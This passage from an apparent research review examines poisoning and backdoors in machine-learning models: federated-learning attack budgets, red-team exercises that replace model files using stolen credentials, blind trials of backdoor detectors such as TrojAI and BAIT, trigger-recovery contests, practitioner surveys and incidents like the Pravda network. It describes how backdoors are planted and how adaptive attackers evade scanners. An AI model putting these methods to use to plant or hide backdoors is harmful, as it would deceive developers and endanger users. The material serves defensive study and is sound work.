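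The server also needs the length of each update. Systems that use secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the combined update, would need another way to check the length.

### Federated learning under production conditions

Researchers had often simulated 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, considered this unrealistic for systems that train on people's phones. To control 25% of clients in a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones.

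"Back to the Drawing Board" puts the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons local data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and sends invented updates. The second attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked phones and keep it hidden. For a keyboard app with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy. That is a lot to spend on making a keyboard app worse, but some attackers could afford it.

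Random selection also limits the attacker. In the experiment on recognising handwritten characters, the server chose 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of the clients has three or four of them, and can expect one to take part in only two or three rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks on general accuracy and designed stronger ones than those in the literature. With plain averaging and no defence, they report these accuracies:

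| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Invented updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shoppers' purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper calls this highly robust, because earlier work had claimed that a single malicious client could stop a system with plain averaging from learning anything. But a loss of nine or ten points is serious. The paper is also inconsistent about the handwriting task, since a later section gives a loss of about two points for invented updates and five for poisoned data. The 0.01% figures for the other two experiments are hard to interpret, because those experiments normally had 1,000 and 5,000 clients, and 0.01% of either number is less than one client.

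The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With clipping, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point at these shares of malicious clients, and in most settings even when 1% of clients were malicious. The attackers who sent invented updates knew the clipping threshold and made their updates as large as it allowed, so the test covered adaptive attackers. Trimmed mean and Multi-krum, which are more elaborate, did no better. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Multi-krum selects whole updates, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of clients. Limiting how much data each client contributes was also effective against poisoned data.

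Clipping did worse when the attack lasted longer. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending invented updates, accuracy fell by up to five points with clipping but did not fall with the two elaborate rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider federated learning between a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals. In this setting, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test invented updates because they argued that contracts and professionally maintained software make such an attack unlikely. This argument is about incentives, and a hospital whose systems an outsider controls for months would be a counterexample.

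### Objections and a newer test

The threat depends largely on the share of clients an attacker can control, and not everyone accepts the low figures. According to *XFED* (2026), an attacker could compromise many clients at once by spreading malware, exploiting a common software flaw or tampering with a software update. Its proposed attack doesn't require the compromised clients to communicate with one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that someone who controlled that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or holding data to ransom. Their argument is convincing for a criminal who wants money, but less so for a saboteur who wants to damage this particular model.

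Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors, which the 2021 experiments had left out. They ran six attacks on images, text and tables under an idealised condition, in which clients had similar data and reliable devices, and a practical one, in which clients' data, computing power and connections differed. The server chose ten of 100 clients at random in each round, and 1% to 10% of clients were malicious. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds instead of relying on its value at the end of training.

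In the idealised condition, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under practical conditions the results varied greatly. On one tabular dataset, one attack stayed effective but three others were much less successful. On another, an attack reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share. Several attacks on images and text still worked well. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors are a real danger, though idealised tests exaggerate it.

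The share of clients their practical attacker controls is still at least ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible. They also tested without any defence, so their results can't show whether clipping would have stopped the backdoors. They chose this set-up because most existing software for federated learning has little protection. Of the 14 platforms they list, 11 have no stated defence against poisoning. Until someone tests clipping against backdoors with a realistic share of malicious clients, the 2021 result gives developers evidence about general accuracy only.

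### Exercises with stolen credentials

A company can also hire testers to attack its own training platform, an exercise often called red-teaming. The testers start with the kind of password or access token an intruder might steal and try to change something important. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes seven scenarios that he and his colleagues at IBM X-Force Red, which sells security services, have carried out for clients. The report shows that these attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed, because it doesn't state how many clients the team tested or how many attempts failed.

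The testers usually found credentials in ordinary places, such as shared folders, public code repositories and data scientists' coding notebooks. With read access they could copy models. With write access to a code repository they could edit a training script, which the platform then fetched and ran.

In the scenario on Amazon's SageMaker platform, the stolen account had read-only access to the platform but could read and write in the separate storage service that held the model files. This was enough to replace a registered model. A company that reviewed permissions only on the training platform would have considered the account harmless.

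Hawkins uses "model poisoning" in yet another sense. Some model files can contain code that runs when someone loads them, and the testers' replacement file contained code that gave them control of the machine. They did not change the model's learned behaviour. But a platform that deploys a replaced file without noticing would presumably deploy a backdoored checkpoint too. Malware scanners would be less likely to catch the backdoor, since it is in the parameters rather than in code.

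A signature could prevent the replacement. After training, the developer signs the model file's hash with a secret key, and the deployment system refuses any file that doesn't match the signature. Hawkins recommends verifying the integrity of models but doesn't report testing this. Testers could replace the model file in a copy of the system and see whether the new file loads. They should also check whether the stolen account can create a valid signature. A signature protects the model only after signing, so if an intruder has already edited the training script, the developer will sign a poisoned model.

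Access limits reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. Hawkins suggests separate accounts for training systems, tokens that expire, a second login step and restrictions on which network addresses can reach the model files. Testers can check each measure by repeating the exercise with it in place. In his scenario on Microsoft's Azure platform, the testers tricked a data scientist into granting them an access token, so a second login step might not have stopped them.

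Logs can reveal an attack but not prevent it. One of Hawkins's rules looks for a single account that lists the models, downloads one and uploads files within 24 hours. The rule detected his simulated attack, but he gives no false-alarm rate, and a data scientist who downloads a model, improves it and saves it again would leave much the same record. A useful exercise would therefore also test the rule on several weeks of ordinary work and measure how long someone takes to respond to the alert.

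None of the seven scenarios involves changing a dataset, although an attacker who stole an account with write access could presumably do so. Testers could test this by using such an account to add a few harmless, marked records to a copy of the training data and checking whether the next training run accepts them.

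## Blind trials of poisoning detectors

A developer who has downloaded a model can run a poisoning detector on it before using it. The people who built the detector have usually tested it on backdoors they planted themselves. In a blind trial, somebody else trains a mixture of clean and poisoned models, keeps secret which are which, and scores each detector on how well it tells the two kinds apart.

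### How organisers score a detector

A detector typically gives each model a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

- False alarm rate: clean models that set off an alarm, divided by all clean models.
- Missed detection rate: poisoned models that set off no alarm, divided by all poisoned models.
- Area under the curve (AUC): the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

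Suppose a detector scores three poisoned models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one poisoned and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector misses one poisoned model and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three but also flags a clean one.

The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold a developer needs. If 5% of clean models score higher than every poisoned model and the other 95% score lower than every poisoned model, the AUC is 0.95, but the developer can't catch any poisoned models without accepting a false alarm rate of at least 5%.

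### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a large series of blind trials called TrojAI, run by NIST. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 models across the programme, about half of them with a backdoor.

Each round covered one kind of task. The organisers published a labelled training set of models and kept a test set on NIST's servers. In most rounds they also kept a holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, which ran without network access, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. The organisers published fewer training models as the programme went on, from 1,000 in the first image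 round to 12 in the first round on large language models.

The organisers first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of being poisoned incurs a penalty of 6.9 points, while giving it 90% incurs only 2.3. Teams therefore put much of their effort into adjusting their stated confidence. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy by answering only 0 or 0.92, although another of its submissions separated clean models from poisoned ones better. The organisers eventually made AUC the main measure.

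Most detectors used one of two approaches. In weight analysis, a team computes statistics of a model's parameters and trains a classifier to recognise the values typical of poisoned models. This is fast and needs no inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on small malware detectors but 0.75 on object detection, and in a comparison on one dataset it worked less well on larger models. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. This takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. The table gives the best results from selected rounds, except in the last row, which covers all the detectors submitted.

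| Round | Task of the models | Models in test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
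| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Large language models, instruction-tuned | 136 | Below 0.6 |

The perfect score in April 2024 is unlikely to be luck. If six of the 12 models were poisoned, a detector that guessed would rank them all correctly about once in 924 tries. One of the winning methods, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted reply instead of the trigger. It takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word of that reply, adds it to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words each time. In a poisoned model, the words of the planted reply are so closely linked that the first can lead the model to produce the rest. On 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. Because BAIT needs a fixed reply to find, it should do worse on a backdoor that makes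 a model comply with any harmful request.

Six months later, no detector did much better than chance. Cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 a team would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. Reese and colleagues say poisoning is generally hard to detect in language models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be subtler, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

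According to the closing assessment, detectors can reduce the risk, but a method that works on images needs substantial rework for text, and large language models remain an unsolved problem. The programme also did little work on reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

### Recovering triggers in a public competition

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a different kind of contest, in which contestants knew that every model was poisoned and had to find the triggers. The organisers poisoned five copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model through the human ratings used in its safety training. Each copy had its own trigger, which made it comply with harmful requests. A separate model rated the safety of the answers, and the organisers added up the average ratings for the five copies.

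The total was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, about 91% of that drop. The next two reached −29.7 and −20.4, and the last did slightly worse than using no trigger. The second-place entry recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

The contest had no clean models, so these results don't measure false alarms. The top two teams also compared the five copies with one another to see which tokens training had changed most. For four of the copies, this let the winners cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that someone checking a single downloaded model is unlikely to have other such copies to compare it with.

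For one copy, the winners found a string that produced even worse answers than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. So a string can make a model misbehave even if nobody planted it. TrojAI's teams had the same difficulty with clean models, where accidental shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, often caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans.

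### Scanners for downloaded language models

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* has some of the strongest results among recent scanners for open-weight language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger.

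Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The second problem could arise even with an unsophisticated attacker, because clean training alone made one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors ignore such inputs.

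A scanner can also come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a public reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The method's top suggestions were closely related to the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a developer who tried them would have seen nothing suspicious.

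### What an alarm is worth when poisoned models are rare

In TrojAI about half of all models were poisoned. On a public model repository the share is presumably far smaller, which changes what an alarm means. If a share *p* of models is poisoned, and a detector catches a share *d* of these and has a false alarm rate *f*, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table applies this to 100,000 models and a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models with 5% false alarms.

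| Models poisoned | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, fewer than 2% of the detector's alarms are real, although it would look very good in a trial with equal numbers of clean and poisoned models. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is that low, organisers would have to run it on roughly 3,300 clean models without any false alarms. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models, including both clean and poisoned ones.

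Scanning can still be useful. If a developer can choose among several equivalent models, wrongly rejecting one in 20 does little harm. If the model is hard to replace, an alarm is a reason for a slower investigation. Counting only the models that a second detector also flags would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to about 24%, if the second detector is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first's. They probably aren't fully independent, since a natural shortcut in a clean model could cause a false alarm in both.

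Scanning is most informative when the developer has reason to be suspicious, such as an unknown publisher whose name resembles a famous one. If one in ten such models is poisoned, two thirds of the alarms are real. If only one in 1,000 is poisoned, a model that sets off no alarm still has about a one in 9,500 chance of being poisoned. That reduction is small in absolute terms, and it applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the detector can find.

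### Whether detectors learn the organisers' habits

Trial organisers have to plant hundreds of backdoors using a limited number of methods, so a detector may learn to recognise those methods instead of anything common to all backdoors. NIST warned on the TrojAI leaderboard that scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

The programme's own analyses give this objection some support. When the testers ran detectors from the February 2021 image round on the models from two earlier image rounds, one team's good results largely disappeared, while another team's held up fairly well. In the April 2024 round, the testers also trained simple classifiers on the language models' internal activations to detect inputs containing the trigger. The average AUC was 0.998 when the organisers had trained the model to give the planted reply immediately after the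 trigger, but 0.865 when they had placed the reply at a random later point in the text.

The organisers also admitted only strong backdoors. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Four detectors scored perfectly, but when the testers later ran them on 12 models whose backdoors had failed this requirement, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. The result was more reassuring in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. However, Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor worked in under 2% of single tries, so it would not have qualified for the April 2024 test.

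One remedy is to test detectors on kinds of backdoor that their builders have not seen. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) did this with a scanner that looks for trigger tokens in a model's parameters without running the model. The researchers fixed the scanner's rule before building new trigger designs to test it on. The scanner identified a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors they had planted in two small models.

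They then let the attacker adapt to the scanner, and the scanner recovered none of 16 triggers. The backdoor still worked every time in eight of those models, so evading the scanner had not weakened it there. Unfamiliar attacks were a much easier test than an attacker who knew the defence, as with the data filters that Koh and colleagues defeated.

Mazeika (2023) describes a competition in which some contestants designed backdoors to evade detection, and the organisers used the winning design in the final round of detector tests. This makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning to recognise backdoors made in one fixed way, but it still tests only the evasions that contestants thought of before the deadline.

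### Finding the poisoned data

All these trials concern finished models. TrojAI largely excluded the search for poisoned training data, because a buyer often can't see the data. A buyer who finds a backdoor may only need to reject the model, but the developer who trained it also needs to know which source the poison came from, or the next model may have the same backdoor.

Repairing the model doesn't answer that question either, and repair is difficult. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it removed by the share of the model's ordinary ability that it kept. One method scored 0.97 on image classifiers, but the best score on a leaderboard for language models in late 2024 was about 0.52.

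If a scanner recovers the trigger, a developer who has the training data can search the data for it. The search fails if the scanner has found a different string that also activates the backdoor. If the scanner only raises an alarm, the developer can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different data source each time, and see when the alarm stops. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run but not for pretraining.

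A detector that scores individual records can identify a bad source even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 20 contractors supply 1,000 examples each, and one has poisoned 100 of its examples. A detector that flags 80% of poisoned examples and 2% of clean ones would flag about 98 from that contractor and about 20 from each of the others. Only 17% of the flagged examples would be poisoned, but the developer could tell from the counts which contractor's data to inspect.

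## Surveys of practitioners and recorded incidents

Researchers carried out nearly all the poisoning attacks described so far. Surveys and incident records can help show whether other people carry out such attacks and whether developers test for them, but both kinds of evidence are limited. The surveys are also easy to misread, because an organisation can worry about poisoning without having suffered or tested for it.

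### Concern about poisoning

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Eighteen of these had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. The interviewers read out a list of attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model by querying it) and four chose backdoored models. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

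Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first among the organisations' concerns because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay by name. Only six organisations would assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

Practitioners mention poisoning much less often in answer to an open question than when given a list. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, recruited largely through direct messages to the researchers' own contacts and to members of online machine-learning communities. The survey began with an open question about the most pressing security challenges. Seven answers mentioned poisoning, while 35 concerned ordinary security problems such as access control.

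Later the participants read short descriptions of several attacks and explained why each did or didn't matter to them. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. In eight answers, participants doubted that any attacker would bother.

Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them, but those whose own systems had been circumvented were not measurably more worried than other participants. High concern in a survey may therefore reflect what people have read more than what has happened to them.

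A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little because it sampled only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five of the eight participants with experience of neural networks thought poisoning was the most likely attack on them.

### Experience of poisoning

Grosse and colleagues also asked their 139 participants whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened.

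| What the 24 participants described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, an anonymous participant said that employees of a partner company had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation, and that this had harmed the models. This is the clearest account of real poisoning in any of these surveys, though it comes from only one person. The attackers match the labelling contractor, one of the four reference attackers described earlier.

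Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 5%. The nine unclassifiable replies could include more cases.

Another participant described an accident that looked like a poisoning attack. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that a new detection model performed worse than the previous one.

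A 2025 survey reported a rate nearly 20 times as high. IO, which sells a security and compliance platform, says 26% of organisations in the UK and US had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), the research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 security managers.

It seems unlikely that a quarter of all organisations suffered poisoning and noticed it, since specialists in the TrojAI trials often failed to recognise poisoned models. Some managers may have counted bad data, or false documents that a chatbot had looked up, as poisoning. In the 2022 survey, 19 of the 24 reported circumventions were either not attacks on machine learning or impossible to classify, which the researchers learned only because they had asked for descriptions. IO also sells products to worried companies. Still, attacks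 may have become more common since 2022, and a security manager may hear of incidents that a machine-learning engineer doesn't.

Other large surveys use broader categories. Gartner (2025) asked 302 security leaders about the previous 12 months. Of these, 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications, and 32% reported one that exploited an application's prompt. In its 2026 study of data breaches, IBM found that roughly one in five organisations had suffered an attack on an AI model or application. A summary by the law firm Baker Donelson gives 21%, up from 13% a year earlier, and lists data poisoning among the costliest types of attack. Some organisations evidently blame poisoning for their losses, but the rate of poisoning can't be calculated from a total for all attacks on AI.

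### Whether developers test for it

None of the academic surveys reports how many organisations stage poisoning attacks on their own models, but indirect evidence suggests that few did in the years covered. In the 2020 interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that hadn't answered satisfactorily.) Five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of such attacks. Kumar and colleagues also described attack exercises on machine-learning systems as unexplored by everyone except Facebook. One of the 139 participants in the 2022 survey mentioned having seen poisoning in a penetration test.

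Companies now run many more attack exercises, but often on finished products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) sums up Microsoft's experience in eight lessons, and none of their headings mentions training data. Testers who receive a finished chatbot can try thousands of hostile prompts in a week, but they can't poison the data the developer has already trained it on.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a US government programme in which intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' data stores and computing clusters, but says it is unclear how such an exercise would work for poisoning of pretraining data. One option, proposed by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, is to plant harmless backdoors in a real pretraining run, which needs the developer's cooperation.

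### How research assumptions compare with practice

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners about their data and models to see whether researchers assume realistic attackers. They recruited the practitioners through social media, personal contacts and online communities between April and July 2023, and 201 answered every question.

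Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and 6.6% of participants said theirs was public. To exploit an ordinary backdoor, an attacker must also be able to submit inputs to the finished model. Only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model.

But an attacker can also tamper with data before the company collects it. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked how much of the training data came from public sources, and compared the answers with the amounts that researchers had altered in 17 papers on poisoning and 32 on backdoors.

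| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers that altered this much | Backdoor papers that altered this much | Practitioners who took this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

(A further 20.7% of practitioners didn't answer. The last two figures are estimates, because the questionnaire used different ranges.)

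In most of the papers, the attacks altered 10–30% of the data, but few practitioners took that much of their data from public sources. The researchers conclude that academic threat models overstate the attacker's power. The overstatement is probably larger than this comparison suggests, because public data come from many places. A company that takes half its data from the web doesn't give any one attacker control over that half.

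The criticism applies less to newer work on language models, which uses far smaller shares of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with less than 0.01% of the training tokens. The criticism still applies to some experiments on agents. In one test, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the web data. Poisoning that much is plausible for a publisher or a major supplier but not for a stranger.

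Research and practice are closer on model reuse. Of the practitioners, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers (37.5%) studied a victim who fine-tunes someone else's model. In the 2020 interviews, no organisation picked an attack on the machine-learning supply chain as its greatest threat.

Practitioners' datasets were often small. Just over half worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, and 9.6% had data of about the same dimensions as MNIST, which is used in many experiments that need little compute. For these companies, an experiment on a small classifier may be more relevant than one on a language model. However, the survey is from 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover companies that have since built agents on top of large models.

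These threat models also overlook insiders, because the questions that define them concern access by third parties. A company that keeps its data private therefore counts as closed to attack, even if a hired labeller could sabotage the data, as apparently happened in a case reported in the 2022 survey.

### What the known incidents document

Confirming a case of poisoning requires evidence that the poisoned material reached the training data, that the model's behaviour changed, and that the material caused the change. No well-known incident has public evidence of all three.

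| Incident | Reached training data | Model's behaviour changed | Cause shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Yes, by published accounts | Yes, within 24 hours | Plausible, not tested |
| Pravda network | Reached a public web archive; training unknown | Not shown for trained-in content | No |
| Nightshade | Unknown for commercial models | In experiments | In experiments |
| Poison Fountain (2026) | Reached a public web archive; training unknown | Not shown | No |

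Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter to learn conversation from its users. In Kakkad and colleagues' retelling, users sent it abusive tweets, the bot retrained itself on them, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse of its own. If that account is right, Tay was poisoned through user feedback. But a chatbot can also post abuse because a user asks it to repeat something, or because the conversation it is answering contains abuse, and neither changes its parameters. Telling these causes apart would require Tay's training records or a copy of the bot that had never learned from those users, and outsiders have neither.

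The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If these pages passed developers' filters at the same rates as ordinary pages in the three public pipelines described earlier, about 80 to 6,100 of them would remain.

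DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from the Pravda articles. Its method was to give a model the first sentence of an article and see whether the model reproduced the rest. This works best on a large model that hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. DFRLab used one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda content was published.

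The researchers therefore tried older propaganda. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It also reproduced a press release that Chinese state television had paid to distribute, so text that a publisher pays to place can reach a model, even though automatically placed advertisements apparently don't. Both texts were almost certainly in the training data, but RT and Chinese state television had published them openly. A model that can recite an article when given its first line also won't necessarily repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about the subject.

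Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages of a fake news site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, and the model reproduced none of the content DFRLab tested it on. Archived pages don't always reach the training set, and DFRLab takes this result as evidence of that. But the test doesn't show it, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

DFRLab also writes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, and that only full retraining can remove harmful content that a model has learned. The evidence for both claims is weak. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary post-training on clean data removed most of the planted product preferences, although political claims might last longer.

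Earlier investigations found chatbots repeating Russian propaganda, but those chatbots had retrieved it from the web while answering. Retrieval doesn't change the model, and the developer can stop it by blocking the website. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, this speed strongly suggests retrieval, since developers don't normally retrain large models overnight. A simple check is to ask again with web search off. If the claim disappears, it was probably not in the model's parameters.

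Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Nightshade, a tool that artists use to slightly alter their pictures before publishing them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns a wrong association, such as drawing cats when asked for dogs. The researchers showed that this works on models they had trained themselves. There seems to be no public case of anyone tracing a fault in a commercial generator to Nightshade. The number of artists who use the tool is a poor measure of its effect, because a developer may never collect the altered pictures or may filter them out.

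People who work in AI development started the Poison Fountain campaign, according to Red Hot Cyber's article *Poisoning AI Data* (January 2026). They ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to deliberately false material, which is meant to enter training sets and make models less accurate. Public evidence shows only that crawlers have collected the material. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the campaign's text in Common Crawl, but only from addresses that its developers ran.

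None of these incidents involved a secret trigger, the feature researchers most often include when they simulate attacks on language models. The Pravda network and Poison Fountain openly publish large amounts of readable text. The simulation closest to this is the comment experiment by Graf and colleagues.

### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

Real attacks may be common but rarely detected or reported. A good backdoor leaves ordinary test scores unchanged, and the attacker may not have used it yet. Even when a model visibly misbehaves, tracing the fault to poisoning requires the training data, which large developers rarely publish. Those who find poisoned data have little reason to announce it and no established way to do so. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues note in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) that AI security incident reporting still lacks practical standards.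 *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that organisations have no clear procedure for detecting attacks on a model's integrity, identifying the attacker or repairing the damage.

Alternatively, real attacks may be rare because they are difficult and seldom worthwhile. Most companies in the 2023 survey kept outsiders away from their training data, and Grosse and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why so few incidents are known. Web filters discard much of what an attacker plants. The attacker may also have to wait months for the next model, without knowing whether the poisoned data was included. Easier methods exist for most purposes. Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a lie can publish it where the chatbots will retrieve it, and someone who wants a company's data can send a phishing email. In a limited search, Carlini and colleagues also found no maliciously replaced images.

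How far the lack of cases supports the second reading depends on how often an attack would become public. Call that probability *q*. It is the chance that somebody notices the problem, correctly identifies poison as the cause and then says so. If *N* attacks have taken place independently, the chance that none has become public is

(1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is 1%, there is about a 5% chance that 300 attacks would all remain unknown, and if *q* is 25%, the chance is about the same for ten attacks. Nobody has measured *q*. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues tried to find out how easily practitioners would detect an attack, but they had to discard the answers because they clustered around the middle of the scale and carried too little information.

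The probability *q* must differ greatly between types of attack, though. Users would quickly notice a chatbot that turned abusive or a filter that stopped working, so the shortage of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence that successful crude sabotage of widely used models is rare. For a backdoor that activates only on a trigger, *q* might be close to zero, and the shortage of cases is very little evidence either way about such attacks.

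## Using the results to decide where to harden a data pipeline

Nobody knows how often real attackers poison training data, so a developer can't rank the weak points of a pipeline by past losses. The developer can instead use simulated attacks to estimate, for each entry point, how much poisoned data an attacker could get into the training set and how much it would take to do harm. An entry point needs better protection if an attacker could get in more than the harmful amount.

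### A procedure in six steps

1. Map every source of data and pre-trained parts, and everyone who can change them before or during training.
2. Choose plausible attackers for each entry point.
3. Measure the inclusion probability at each entry point.
4. Retrain a smaller proxy model with increasing doses of poison to find the harmful budget, the smallest amount that causes unacceptable behaviour.
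5. Repeat the measurements with each control switched on.
6. Compare how much each control reduces the risk with what it costs.

The map should show what each account can actually change, which may be more than its owner is supposed to change. In the SageMaker exercise described earlier, for instance, an account with read-only access to the platform could still replace a model. The developer should also note how many samples each attacker could submit before the next training run.

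The developer can measure inclusion by planting harmless marked samples, or by adding them to stored copies of the raw data as Graf and colleagues did, and counting how many reach the final training set. These samples should resemble real poison. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the Gopher heuristic, a common set of filtering rules, accepted poisoned documents from two published attacks more often than the clean versions. The poison had lengthened short documents or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers, and the rules are more likely to accept longer, more fluent text.

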